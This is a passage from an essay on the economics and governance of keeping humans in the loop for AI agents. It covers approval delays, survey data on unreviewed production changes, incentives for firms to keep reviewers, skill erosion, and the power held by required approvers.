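Requiring a person also slows the work. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for an employee to respond, according to Inc. Russia's account of the company's study of its own staff. A rival's agents that did the same work without waiting could finish up to five times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the employees' answers presumably improved the work, and an agent that waits overnight may not delay anything important. Even so, the pressure to stop requiring a person is considerable. Google DeepMind's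 strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called AI that improves itself a key part of the case for investing in AI, according to The Next Web, so investors may expect companies to need fewer people over time.

Companies sometimes keep people involved when nobody forces them to. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent allowed certain changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was only 56 per cent. The surveys may have reached different firms, so part of the fall could be chance.

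A firm has a good reason to keep a reviewer if it bears the losses from its agent's mistakes. The payments company loses its own money when it pays a forged invoice, so it may keep the clerk even if its competitors don't. A lender that wrongly refuses a customer passes much of the harm to the customer, so lenders are less likely to keep human review voluntarily. A law requiring every lender to have it would at least stop any of them from gaining by dropping it. For frontier AI, a similar law would have to cover companies in several countries, which is why Lifland and colleagues favour an international agreement.

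A rule that requires people can't keep them competent, even if everyone obeys it. They may lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge warned, and future approvers may never learn the work. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires, according to Inc. Russia. If other employers do the same, there may be few experienced engineers in 2040 to give the approvals a law requires. Reading also takes time, and even a non-technical employee at Anthropic would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce.

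Chess players have kept their skill because they spend thousands of hours playing without help and use computers to study their mistakes afterwards. A company might keep its clerks skilled in a similar way, by having them process some invoices by hand each week and compare their work with the agent's. This would cost money every week but help only when the agent fails, so a competitive firm will be tempted to stop.

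Making people necessary also gives power to whoever fills the role. A clerk whose approval is required could hold up a supplier's payment until the supplier offered a bribe. If the company can easily appoint another approver, the clerk has little power to do this, but also little protection against a manager who wants a forged invoice approved. Members of a small licensed profession are harder to replace, so they can refuse improper orders, but they can also charge everyone else for their consent.

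The same problem arises on a much larger scale in AI development. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that humans still select the research goals. Suppose a law required humans to keep selecting them, and AI did everything else. People would remain necessary, but the people needed might be a few dozen employees of a few companies. Everyone else would depend on those employees' judgement, and would have no more power to withhold their own work than if AI selected the goals.
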